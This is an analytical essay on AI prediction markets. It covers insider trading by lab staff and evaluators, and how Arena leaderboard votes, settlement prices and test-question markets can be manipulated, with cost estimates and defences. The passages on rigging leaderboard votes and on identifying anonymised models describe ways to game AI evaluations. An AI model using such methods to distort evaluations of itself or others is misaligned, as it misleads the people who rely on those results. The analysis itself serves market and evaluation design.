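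Gómez-Cram and colleagues looked for such people separately. They flagged 1,950 newly opened accounts that concentrated on one event, traded and earned substantial amounts, and became inactive afterwards. Three of these accounts had traded on the Venezuelan operation, and the largest account's profit matched the figure in Van Dyke's indictment to the dollar. Nobody has published how many of the other accounts belonged to insiders.

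### Leakage scores and false alarms

Nechepurenko tried to measure how much information leaked into each market rather than looking for suspicious accounts. The basic score is

leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

If a contract opens at 20 cents, reaches 60 cents just before the news becomes public and pays $1, the score is 0.5 because half of the price movement came before the news.

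This score doesn't work well for contracts on whether something will happen by a certain date, which is the usual form for bets on product launches. About 87.5% of documented insider cases involve such contracts. For example, a contract on whether a company will release a model by June 30 might open at 40 cents and fall to 25 as weeks pass without a launch. If insiders then push it up to 35 cents the day before the announcement, the score is −0.08, as if no information had leaked, even though insiders raised the price by 10 cents.

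Nechepurenko's correction compares the price just before the event with what it should have been if people knew only that nothing had happened yet. In this example the corrected score is 10/60, or about 0.17. Calculating it requires knowing how quickly the price should have fallen and exactly when the news became public.

That information is often missing. Nechepurenko could compute a score for 88 of the 12,708 Polymarket markets on subjects where insider trading seemed plausible. Only 12 of those scores stayed reasonably stable when the assumed time of the news changed slightly. Just one of the 32 markets connected to known or suspected insider cases was usable. Many of the others depended on words such as "strike" or "custody", which made it hard to say when the event had happened.

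The score can also raise false alarms. A price may rise before an announcement because outsiders noticed public clues, such as a new model name on a company's website. In an early trial on 725 markets, Nechepurenko used the time a market settled as a stand-in for the time of the news, and the scores did not distinguish those markets from a comparison group.

A more basic problem for any method of finding insiders is that they are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 accounts belong to insiders, a test that catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 70 insider accounts and 999 innocent ones. Only about one flagged account in 15 would belong to an insider.

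An employer has far fewer people to check. If only 40 employees knew the launch date, the same test would wrongly flag fewer than one of them on average. The employer still has to connect a wallet to a person, but its records of who opened which files may help. In the Google case, prosecutors rely partly on the engineer's use of the internal tool shortly before he traded.

### The case for letting insiders trade

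People who want insiders in the market argue that without them, the price reflects only what outsiders already know. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't publish a worrying test result, but can move the price towards the truth by betting. Shayne Coplan of Polymarket told 60 Minutes that "people going and having an edge to the market is a good thing". There is some precedent in commodity markets, where companies have always traded on private knowledge of their own business.

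The study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues supports part of this argument because prices seem to depend on a small, well-informed group. Nobody has to trade against that group. On Kalshi, traders who post offers have made money overall even in markets where insiders are active, because of overoptimistic buyers.

There is less evidence that the public learns much from insiders in particular. The one known insider case that Nechepurenko could score was a market on US approval of a bitcoin fund, where only 1.2% of the price movement came before the news. Insiders could have contributed more than this figure suggests, because the price may have been drifting down while they pushed it up. Still, insiders can make money without moving the price far enough for anyone else to notice.

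A price also doesn't show why traders moved it. If the market's estimate of the chance of a safety problem rises from 10% to 40%, readers can't tell whether someone saw a failed test, misunderstood a rumour, or placed a large bet for fun. If the trader is an employee, a short anonymous note from them could be much more useful.

### The case against

The main objection to insider trading is that ordinary traders will leave if they expect to lose to employees, and the market will then lose the money that pays for research. Ordinary traders haven't left Kalshi in large numbers so far, but a narrow market on one model's test results would have few of them to begin with.

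Companies object that the information is theirs. An employee who trades on it warns competitors of launches, delays and weaknesses. The company may then share test results with fewer people, which would be bad for safety if those left out are the ones most likely to spot a problem.

Insiders also gain a reason to keep quiet. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model will fail a safety test, and contracts that pay $1 if it fails cost 20 cents. With $2,000, the engineer can buy 10,000 contracts and make $8,000 if the price doesn't move. If another $2,000 arrives with next month's salary, staying silent until then could double the profit. A $5,000 reward for reporting the flaw today might not outweigh the extra $8,000.

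Holman, writing for a consumer group in *Public Citizen Comment to CFTC on Regulating Prediction Markets*, warns that government officials could both exploit what they know about wars and other events and manipulate those events for profit. A laboratory manager who sets a release date could do both on a smaller scale.

These objections are strongest on a public exchange, where the losing traders pay for information without having agreed to, and the employer hasn't consented to its sale. A sponsor that puts up its own money and gets the employer's consent avoids both problems, but it still has to deal with the incentive to delay.

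### Laboratory staff, evaluators and red-teamers

Under Rule 180.1, the important question is whether a trader owes a duty to the source of the information. Applied to people who learn test results early, the rule probably works out as follows, assuming that the contracts are swaps:

| Person | How they learned the result | Duty to the source | May they trade publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory employee | Internal tests | Yes, to the laboratory | No |
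| Outside evaluator | Early access under a confidentiality agreement | Yes, to the laboratory | No |
| Paid red-teamer | Testing under a confidentiality agreement | Yes, to the client | No |
| Independent tester | Own tests on a public model | Usually none | Probably, if the exchange allows it |

An independent tester who accepts a bounty programme's terms may owe the sponsor a duty if those terms require secrecy about a flaw. The sponsor should therefore say whether people who report flaws may also trade on them.

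Consent matters because the rule is aimed at deception. If a laboratory openly lets its red-teamers bet on their results, they aren't deceiving it. But an outside evaluator can't give that permission for information that belongs to the laboratory, so an institute that wants its testers to trade would need the laboratory's agreement before it receives the model.

Auditors are the closest parallel to outside evaluators. They see a company's accounts before shareholders do, owe the company confidentiality, and publish an opinion that investors rely on. US rules generally bar people who work on an audit from owning any shares in the client, whether or not they have misused confidential information.

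An auditor who never buys shares could still bet on whether a client's profits will beat expectations, so an employer's policy has to cover prediction contracts as well. Evaluators could likewise ban staff from holding any contract on a company whose models they test. Compliance with that ban is easier to check than whether a particular bet used a test result. The ban also protects the evaluator's reputation, because a tester with $8,000 at stake on a model failing a test is hard to trust even if the model really did fail.

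### A ban, disclosure, delay or an internal market

A ban on insider trading is the obvious choice for public exchanges because it is easy to write and protects both the laboratory's secrets and the evaluator's independence. Honest employees will obey it, but dishonest ones can trade through a new wallet or a friend, so some inside information will still affect the price. A company that relies on a ban also needs another way for staff to raise bad news.

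Under a disclosure duty, insiders could trade as long as the market showed who they were. US company executives already have to report trades in their own company's shares within two business days. If a market immediately announced that a laboratory employee had bought "Yes", other traders would follow and the price would move quickly. This would give the public more information but reduce the employee's profit.

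The drawback is that someone with embarrassing news may not want their employer to see their name. A sponsor could verify identities privately and publish only a label such as "works for the developer". If only three people in a laboratory have seen the result, even that label may identify the trader.

A sponsor could remove the reason to keep quiet by requiring anyone who finds a serious flaw to report it to the safety team, then wait two days before trading. The engineer in the earlier example would gain nothing by postponing the report, since the waiting period wouldn't start without it. But if the laboratory announces the flaw during those two days, the trade becomes worthless. The sponsor should then pay for the report itself, as a bounty does.

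Delayed trading is more useful for collecting opinions than discoveries. After months of work, an engineer might think a model is likely to fail but have no result to report. A market can gather such judgements from many people, and a short delay doesn't make them worthless.

In a separate internal market, the laboratory or evaluator subsidises trading among its own staff. It can give them tokens to exchange for cash prizes, so an engineer without savings can still trade on a confident view. No outsider loses money, and the information stays with the organisation that owns it. If the laboratory or evaluator uses an automated market maker, it can also cap its spending in advance.

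Staff may still hesitate to bet against their manager's launch plan, so managers shouldn't be able to see individual trades. The market's price also becomes a new secret. If the internal price implies a 90% chance that a model will fail while "Yes" costs 20 cents on Polymarket, anyone who can see the internal price could profit by buying "Yes" there. An internal market therefore needs a ban on outside trading that covers everyone who can see the price, as well as those who saw the test.

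The public learns nothing from a laboratory's internal market unless someone publishes the price, and the laboratory has an obvious reason to withhold a price it dislikes. An outside evaluator could make access to the price a condition of its work, or the laboratory could commit in advance to publishing the price after 30 days. The delay would give the laboratory time to fix a flaw, and the published record would show whether its staff had expected the problem.

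## Settlement when traders can change the result

A ban on insider trading does not stop traders who have no inside information but can change the result. They are a particular risk when a contract depends on something the public can influence, such as a vote.

Polymarket's contracts on the best AI model, like Kalshi's, settle on the Arena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena). Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, gives the terms of one that ended on November 30, 2025. The company with the highest-scoring model at noon, New York time, would win. Ties would be broken alphabetically by company name, so Google would beat xAI. If the leaderboard was offline at noon, the market would stay open until it came back.

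Terms vary by contract. One for December 31, 2026, also on Struct, settles by Arena rank first, then unrounded score, then alphabetical order. Another Struct contract paid "Yes" if a company reached or tied for the top score by the end of 2025. To win that kind of contract dishonestly, a trader would need to put the company in the lead only briefly, on any day before the deadline.

### When changing the result pays

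Suppose a trader holds contracts that each pay $1 and can do something to make them more likely to win. Doing it pays, on average, if

contracts held × change in the chance of winning > cost of moving the source

The cost of changing the result should include the risk of getting caught, but not the price of the contracts, because the trader has already spent that money.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finishing first on a leaderboard. A trader buys 10,000 "Yes" contracts, which pay $1 each if the model wins. Such a large order pushes up the price, so the trader pays an average of 30 cents per contract, or $3,000 in total. The trader believes that 1,000 extra votes, at $2 each, would raise the chance to 70%. The votes would cost $2,000 and add $5,000 to the expected payout, bringing it to $7,000. After subtracting the cost of the contracts and votes, the plan makes $2,000 on average.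 If the leaderboard discards three of every four of these votes as suspicious, the trader needs 4,000 of them, which cost $8,000, and the plan loses $4,000 on average.

Someone planning this from scratch would pay up to $4,000 for the votes. Someone who already owned the contracts for honest reasons would gain by paying up to $5,000, so people who arrive without bad intentions can also be a risk.

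Total trading volume is a poor measure of how much a manipulator could make. The November contract had $514,000 of volume from 1,302 traders. In several of its last trades, someone bought 2,000 "No" contracts at 99.9 cents each. Each of those trades added about $2,000 to the volume, but the buyer could make only $2 from it. Volume also counts a contract again every time it changes hands, so it can be inflated by wash trading, in which people trade between related accounts without taking real risk. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at Columbia University found signs of wash trading on Polymarket, though they describe their figures as estimates.

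Liquidity, the value of the offers waiting in the market, is a better guide than volume to how much a manipulator could use. A contract on which model would be best on April 17, 2026, had $40,000 of volume but $8,000 of liquidity, according to Accrue. The December 2026 contract on the Chinese company Z.ai had $2,000 of volume and $41,764 of liquidity. Even liquidity overstates what a manipulator could use, because it includes offers at unattractive prices.

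Trading volume can also understate the incentive to change the result. Late in the November market, someone spent $35 on 35,000 "Yes" contracts at 0.1 cents each, which would have paid out $35,000 if they had won. There is no sign that this buyer tried to change the result, and at that price the company was presumably too far behind for a few votes to matter.

### What it costs to move a leaderboard

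Visitors to Arena ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A model with a 10-point lead wins only about 51.4% of its comparisons with the model behind it. As a rough guide, if a model has 10,000 votes and wins half of them against equally good opponents, about 300 extra wins would raise its score by 10 points. A model with 1,000 votes would need only about 30.

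Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated Arena offline without bot protection and estimated that roughly 1,000 votes could change the ranking. More than 95% of the time, they could also tell which model had written an answer, so hiding the models' names is a weak defence.

The live Arena site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people can vote and a system for detecting malicious users. Huang and colleagues worked with Arena's developers to add further defences, including logins and extra tests to keep out bots. They concluded that the defences make manipulation much more expensive, so the 1,000-vote figure does not apply to the live leaderboard. By another estimate, a crude attempt could take more than 10,000 votes to gain one place, because only about 1% of new comparisons involve any given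 model.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that they could change the leader in a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models by reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine. They chose those votes using the complete data. A member of the public can't delete other people's votes or choose which two models Arena shows, so the nine added votes indicate how narrow the lead was and aren't a realistic estimate of how many an outsider would need.

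Oyarhoseini and colleagues found no way to change the leader with up to 5% more votes in three of the six other datasets they examined, including one of 29,849 votes on models that interpret images. They also tried a stricter test, which required the lower-ranked model to move ahead by more than the margin of error. That took about 13 times as many changes on average. A contract could apply the same test by paying $1 only if the lead is larger than the margin of error, and otherwise splitting the dollar between the closest models. A trader who pushed a model's lead past that margin would then gain 50 cents a contract instead of $1.

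No published investigation appears to have documented bettors rigging Arena's votes to win a contract. In an online post, since removed, an anonymous user claimed to have done it with a script and made at least $10,000. The claim remains unconfirmed, and Arena replied that a script would not get past its defences.

Some people can change the result without casting false votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it joins the leaderboard. Arena's staff therefore have some control over when a new model can win. A company chooses when to release its model, and Arena removes a model if the company withdraws access within 30 days. A ban on insider trading should cover the people who make these decisions at Arena and at the company.

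Arena publishes its ranking code, some of its voting data and a log of changes to its method. Outsiders can use these to check the calculation, but they can't check votes that Arena hasn't released.

### Companies that choose which scores to publish

Companies can also test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels and then decide which one to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 such models from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

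Every score depends partly on luck, so the best of several scores is likely to be too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models scored between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a developer that can pick the higher score benefits from the error. If it tested 27 identical copies, each with a margin of 21 points either way, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average.

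LMArena's stronger answer was that people keep voting after a model's release, so the effect of luck fades. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as more votes arrive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger simulated gains, but it describes them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Neither side was neutral, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

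The timing of settlement matters most to traders, because a model can win a contract on a lucky score a few days after its release, even if later votes correct that score. Arena still lets companies test several versions of a model privately, but it now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. The November 2025 contract made no exception for preliminary scores. Excluding them would make a contract harder to win by luck, but it might leave out the best new model for weeks.

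Picking the best version can also produce real improvement, as LMArena argued, but that improvement may be specific to Arena. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They found limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to votes by people. Still, an evaluator should probably not use a contract on Arena scores to find out which model is best at, say, finding software flaws.

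### Who pays when someone moves the result

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* uses a model to explain why ordinary contract buyers bear the loss. In the model, a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an asset's price ends above a set level. The buyer may be an ordinary trader or a manipulator.

After a manipulator buys the contract, someone buys or sells the asset itself. If that order raises the price, the manipulator can leave the price alone. If it lowers the price, the manipulator buys the asset at the last moment to push the price back up.

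The asset's dealer knows this could happen but can't tell who bought the contract. So it treats a late purchase of the asset as a possible attempt to push up the price, and raises the price less than it otherwise would. This hurts an ordinary contract buyer, because after an early sale even a genuine late purchase may not raise the price enough for the contract to pay. In the paper's example, the contract's chance of paying falls from 50% to 47%, while its price stays at 50 cents.

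The paper's formulas imply that a manipulator makes about 4% of the contract purchases in that example. For every 1,000 contracts sold, ordinary buyers lose about $28. The manipulator spends $6 of that on moving the asset's price and keeps $2. The other $20 goes to the contract's market maker, which sells contracts for 50 cents that are worth 48 cents on average, and so has little reason to complain about manipulation. Competition can't remove the market maker's profit, because contracts on the price falling have the same problem, and if the two together cost less than $1, anyone could buy both and make a certain profit.

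The researchers then looked for manipulation in Polymarket's contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise over five minutes. They selected the 10% of these periods in which buying or selling of Bitcoin in the last ten seconds was most one-sided compared with the rest of the period. When those late trades went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in other periods.

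Over about two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods. Market makers lost $0.6 million, although the model predicts they would gain, and everyone else lost $7.6 million. The researchers identified the 821 accounts by their profits in those periods, so some may belong to people who were lucky or well informed.

A change in Polymarket's rules provides better evidence. In August 2026 it stopped settling on the price at a single moment and began using an average, which from August 14 covered the last 60 seconds. In the 79 days before the change, heavy late trading against a side with at least a 90% chance succeeded 27% of the time. In the 79 days from August 14, that rate was 2.5%, about the same as in normal periods.

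The profits of 921 accounts the researchers had identified before the change fell from $7.4 million to $8,000. Some of that fall was to be expected because they had chosen the accounts for their past profits, but that choice can't explain why the late trading stopped changing results.

### Moving a price without changing the result

Earlier research on manipulation was more reassuring, but it dealt with people who trade to mislead others about the likely result, not people who change it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* summarises three of these studies. In Hanson and Oprea's (2009) model, a manipulator can make prices more accurate by giving informed traders more money to win, much as noise traders do in Kyle's model. In laboratory markets run by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), the other traders expected biased orders and allowed for them. Rhode and Strumpf (2008) found that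 attempts to manipulate real markets moved prices only briefly.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi planned a test of whether other traders undo random bets in real-money markets on Manifold. They had already moved prices at random in 817 markets and recorded the prices every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to manipulate in markets with more traders, more trading volume and an outside estimate of the probability. A market on one model's safety test would probably lack all three, so a company that wanted its model to look safe might be able to distort the price for weeks.

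Other traders correct a false price because they expect to profit when the market settles. Suppose an event has a 20% chance and a manipulator pushes the "Yes" price to 60 cents. Anyone who sells "Yes" at that price makes 40 cents on average. But if the manipulator also raises the chance to 70%, the seller loses 10 cents on average. Well-informed traders who suspect somebody can rig the result therefore have no reason to correct the price, and may even buy "Yes".

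In a laboratory experiment, managers who suspected that someone might be manipulating a market trusted it less and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it.

### Protecting the result

Averaging worked for Bitcoin because a push in the last ten seconds affects only a sixth of a 60-second average. It would work less well on Arena, where each vote also counts towards every later score. If a contract settled on the average of 30 daily scores, false votes cast on the last day would affect only one of the 30 scores, but those cast before the first day would affect them all. To prevent this, the sponsor would have to calculate each day's score from new votes only, which would make the daily scores much noisier.

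A longer contract also helped with Bitcoin. In Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, trading in the last ten seconds rose by about 7%, compared with 50% in the five-minute ones. Over a longer period, the price usually moves far enough from its starting point that a small push can't change the result. A longer contract gives less protection when two models stay almost level for months.

A random closing time makes it harder for a manipulator to time an attack. If a contract is equally likely to settle on any of ten days, and a manipulator can keep a model in first place for only one of them, the plan has a one in ten chance of working. This doesn't help much if false votes stay in the score. Someone also has to draw the time unpredictably, since anyone who knew it in advance would have a large advantage.

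Position caps limit how much a trader can gain from manipulating the result. If changing the result at its source costs $2,000 and raises the chance that a $1 contract pays out by 50 percentage points, a cap below 4,000 contracts makes the manipulation unprofitable. But one exchange can't see what a trader holds on another. A cap also doesn't deter a company that would gain more from the publicity of first place than from any contract.

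A contract could instead pay according to the size of the lead. If it paid one cent for each point of one model's lead over another, a 10-point push would earn 10 cents a contract, even if it changed the winner. But a push would then earn something every time, even when the race wasn't close.

An evaluator that runs its own test can avoid public votes. It can write the questions in secret, publish a digital fingerprint of them before trading starts, and reveal them after settlement. Anyone can then check that the questions match the fingerprint. The evaluator should add random text to the question file before making the fingerprint, because someone could otherwise guess the questions of a short test and use the fingerprint to confirm the guess.

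The fingerprint proves that nobody changed the questions, but the organiser could still have picked ones that give one model an unfair advantage. The people who wrote the test can also try it on public models before anyone else, so they shouldn't trade. A company that runs the model on its own computers will see the questions during the test, so the evaluator should run the test only after trading has closed.

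### Repeatable tests and AI judges on Delphi

Gensyn's Delphi uses AI models to decide which contracts pay. A market's creator can choose a standard commercial model as the judge, which is fast, or an open-source model run in Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment, which is slower but produces a receipt that anyone can use to rerun the judgement. Creators can also pay a specialist provider to do this for them.

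Running a judgement again can expose an operator who lied about the answer, but not a bad question, because the same model with the same instructions and sources will repeat the same mistake. Gensyn says that vague instructions were the easiest way to get a wrong settlement in its trials, and it now gives creators templates with spaces for definitions, sources and unusual cases. An AI judge that reads web pages may also rely on a false one, and a trader with enough at stake might publish such a page.

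The creator writes the judge's instructions and also has money at stake. In the earlier example, the creator made $59 when "Yes" won after the market had given it a 25% chance, and would have lost about $26 if "No" had won. A creator in this position profits from a surprising result, and the instructions they wrote might decide whether there is one.

Neither Gensyn nor the creator can rewrite a market's rules after it opens. This protects traders from a creator who wants to change the terms, but it also prevents anyone from correcting an honest mistake, so traders should read the instructions before they buy. An evaluator using such a system could have someone with no position in the market write the instructions, and test them on past cases with known answers.

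### Letting traders write the test

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose a market in which traders are supposed to influence the result. Besides buying contracts on which model is better at a task, they can submit test questions with correct answers. When the market has collected a set number of questions, K, it calculates the share that each model answered correctly and uses these shares to draw a winner at random. The chance that model i wins is

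e^(θᵢ/τ) / (e^(θ₁/τ) + e^(θ₂/τ) + … + e^(θₙ/τ))

Here θᵢ is model i's share of correct answers. The sponsor chooses τ, called the temperature. A high temperature makes the draw more random, and a low one makes the best-scoring model almost certain to win. With two models and 100 questions, the formula gives:

| Temperature | Chance that A wins if it leads 70 to 60 | Chance that A wins if it leads by one question |
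|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 52.5% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 62.2% |

At the higher temperature, one question has little effect on the result, so a trader gains little by holding back a question that would hurt their favourite. But the worse model then wins 27% of the time despite a clear gap. Collecting more questions reduces this problem. With 1,000 questions and a temperature of 0.02, a one-question lead raises A's chance of winning only from 50% to 51.2%.

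The market uses a version of the LMSR in which b, the number that controls how easily prices move, falls as the evidence improves. Traders earn more for evidence when the outcome is uncertain than when one model is almost sure to win, and the sponsor's loss is still limited. Hossain and colleagues proved that, whatever other traders do, a trader who reports honestly and submits all their evidence could gain at most a small amount, ε, by switching to another strategy.

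The proof assumes that traders already have their evidence and can hide some of it but can't invent or alter it. It also leaves out the cost of writing good questions. In practice, a trader who knows one model's weaknesses could write many questions to exploit them. Suppose models A and B score equally on 80 questions, and one trader supplies another 20 that A gets right and B gets wrong. Even at a temperature of 0.1, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 88%.

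Hossain and colleagues have an AI judge check the questions. Traders can dispute its decisions by putting down a stake. The judge has to reject wrong answers, and should also reject near-copies and questions that have little to do with the task. Limiting how many questions each person can submit would help, as long as people can't open extra accounts.

An evidence market leaves the sponsor with a set of questions it can inspect, which a market that settles on public votes does not. A safety team could discard the 20 one-sided questions and rerun the rest on its own computers. It could also keep the 20, since they might be the best available record of what model B can't do.

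## Prediction markets on AI risk

A contract on which model is better at a task can pay out within weeks, because somebody can run both models and count the correct answers. The outcomes people fear most from AI are much harder to trade. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to settle the contract or collect the money, and lesser disasters might not happen for decades.

### Why an extinction contract can't measure risk

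Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2036 if AI has not caused human extinction by then. At 4% interest, a ten-year government bond that pays $1 in 2036 costs $1/1.04¹⁰, or about $0.68.

The contract and the bond pay the same dollar in every future where anybody can spend it, so people should value them equally. An optimist who thinks extinction is nearly impossible will pay about 68 cents for the contract, the same as for the bond. A pessimist who thinks the risk is 50% should also pay about 68 cents, because extinction would make the bond worthless too. The price therefore stays the same whatever traders believe about extinction, and the 32-cent discount reflects the interest rate rather than a 32% risk of extinction.

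Money would keep some value after a smaller catastrophe. Let p be the chance of the catastrophe, v the value of a dollar afterwards compared with a dollar if it never happens, and B the price of the bond. The contract is then worth

B × (1 − p) / (1 − p + p·v)

With a true risk of 30% and the bond at 68 cents, the formula gives:

| Value of a dollar after the catastrophe | Contract price | Risk implied, after allowing for interest |
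|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 36¢ | 46% |
| The same | 47¢ | 30% |
| Half as much | 56¢ | 18% |
| A tenth as much | 65¢ | 4% |
| Nothing | 68¢ | 0% |

In general, the more a catastrophe would reduce the value of money, the more a prediction market understates its risk. But a dollar could be worth more after a disaster that left people poor but the shops open.

Pessimists can also act on their beliefs by saving less, and if enough of them did, interest rates would rise. But they gain surprisingly little by doing so. For example, suppose someone has $5 million to spend over 50 years, earns no interest, and gets satisfaction that grows with the logarithm of spending. Without any risk, the best plan is to spend $100,000 a year. With a 50% chance that the world will end in five years, the best plan is to spend $182,000 a year until then and $91,000 a year afterwards if the world survives. Switching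 to the second plan is worth only as much to this person as a 3% rise in spending.

### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI will end the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not done so by then. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans are still living on its surface. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes the main idea as "The optimist prepays the pessimist", so that the pessimist can use the money before the predicted end.

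A pessimist who values spending equally now and in 2030 gains on average if the chance of extinction is above 50%. However, the bet is also a 13-year loan at 5.5% a year above inflation. A safe bond paying 2% above inflation would turn $100 into $129 by 2030, while the bet turns it into $200. Caplan does better with the bet than with the bond in any future where he can collect, even if he secretly thinks extinction is likely. Yudkowsky would do better to borrow from a bank at 2%, if one would lend at that rate, because he would have to repay the bank only if the world survived. Someone who needed cash and had been offered a worse loan might take Yudkowsky's side of the bet without worrying about AI.

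The bet also carries credit risk, because a pessimist who spends the money as intended may not have $200 to repay in 2030. Setting aside $200 as security would defeat the purpose, since the pessimist would have less to spend than before the bet. If Caplan thought there was a 35% chance of not being repaid, his expected return would be no higher than the bond's.

Such bets therefore depend on personal trust. Caplan later made a second one with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500. Colbourn also accepted a €10,000 bet on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn put the chance of doom at about 90% if AI reaches general human ability, which he thought was at most five years away. The other bettor put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. Both accepted the same terms, so an outsider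 can infer very little about either estimate from the bet. An exchange that deals with strangers couldn't offer such a bet, because it collects each trader's possible loss in advance.

Some researchers have proposed paying traders before anyone knows the outcome. Self-resolving markets do this by using a later participant's estimate in place of the outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that these markets reward honesty only if traders have a common prior, meaning they would agree if they had all seen the same evidence. People often disagree about the risk of extinction from AI even when they have read the same arguments. If traders expect the later participant to be an optimist, they will earn more by sounding optimistic.

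### Long waits and thin trading

A question that can be settled may still take too long to settle. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 5% chance of a particular kind of AI accident by 2036, and that money would still be useful afterwards. Suppose also that money can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A buyer should pay at most 3.4 cents for a "Yes" contract that pays $1 in ten years. A seller has to put up the rest of the dollar until then, so the seller needs at least 36 cents. Nobody has a reason to trade between those prices, so an old quote of 25% could remain for years.

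An exchange can close this gap by paying interest on traders' money. Manifold, which uses play money, has instead lent users back part of what they bet. It also has a question on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but a user who bets "Yes" can never collect.

Two patient people can bet over a longer period. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse. One way he can win is if world output reaches four times a set level. Caplan would then have to pay, but he also judges whether it is plausible that output has reached that level.

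Small markets can also miss a danger until it is obvious. Asterisk reports that Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets averaged only $8,000. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them put the chance that Germany would exceed 35,000 cases at 3%, and Germany then exceeded that number. The article argues that a story usually attracts enough traders only once it is already big. People might therefore trade heavily on a well-publicised AI dispute and hardly at all on an unreported flaw.

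### Events that can stand in for AI risk

Markets can instead use proxies, which are events that somebody can verify soon and that have some connection with the larger risk. The people who know most about a proxy can often cause it, hide it or delay it:

| Proxy | Who is likely to know first | Who could cause it | Who could hide or delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful incident | Victims and the developer's security staff | Anyone able to misuse the model | The developer, or a victim that fears bad publicity |
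| Model passes a danger threshold in a test | Testers and laboratory staff | Whoever designs the test or coaches the model | A laboratory that tests half-heartedly or publishes late |
| New law | Legislators, their aides and lobbyists | Legislators and the president | Leaders who control the timetable |
| Laboratory announcement | Executives and the staff they tell | Executives | The same executives |

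Traders put far more money into commercial questions about AI than into these proxies. The figures below come from Struct and from Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, except the one on the safety bill, which comes from ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*:

| Polymarket question | Volume | When |
|---|---|---|
| Will Anthropic have the best model at the end of June? | $1.82 million | June 2026 |
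| What will Anthropic be worth when it sells shares to the public? | $319,365 | November 2026 |
| Will the US enact an AI safety bill before 2027? | $99,000 | June 2026 |
| Will OpenAI announce artificial general intelligence before 2027? | $78,000 | June 2026 |
| Will a US moratorium on AI data centres pass before 2027? | $38,162 | 2026 |

The price on the safety bill shows how far a thinly traded market can swing. It was 28% in mid-May, according to Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, and 9% on June 3, although total volume had grown by little more than $1,000 at most. About a week later, CoinRithm's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* put the chance at 35%, which was only the midpoint between the best offer to buy, at 20 cents, and the best offer to sell, at 50 cents. Only $14 had been traded in a day.

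A contract's wording can also let it pay out on events unrelated to the risk it is supposed to measure. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* gives the rules of a similar contract on Kalshi, which would pay "Yes" if a law stopped American language models from being sold abroad. Such a law might have nothing to do with safety. The data-centre contract pays if a moratorium passes anywhere in the United States, even if lawmakers are worried only about electricity bills.

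*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives an example of another kind of informed trader, a congressional aide who may know more than the public about an important vote and can also influence it.

Contracts on announcements depend on even fewer people. The OpenAI contract pays if the company says it has created artificial general intelligence, so an executive could settle it with one sentence, whatever the model can do. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (October 10, 2026) described the figure as too high for investors to ignore, but did not report how much money was behind it. Perhaps a handful of people at Anthropic knew whether a pause was likely, and outsiders could not tell whether any of them had traded.

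Accrue's *Will AI be charged with a crime before 2027?* is an odd incident contract because "Yes" pays only if prosecutors charge the AI itself. If a model caused deaths and prosecutors charged its developer, "Yes" holders would get nothing, but they would be paid if a county prosecutor indicted a chatbot for publicity.

A contract on a test result is probably the most useful kind for an evaluator, who can repeat the test and has some control over who sees the result early. The contract should name the test, the model version and how much effort testers must make. Otherwise a laboratory could keep a model below the threshold by making little effort to find out what it can do.

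### Rewards for causing harm

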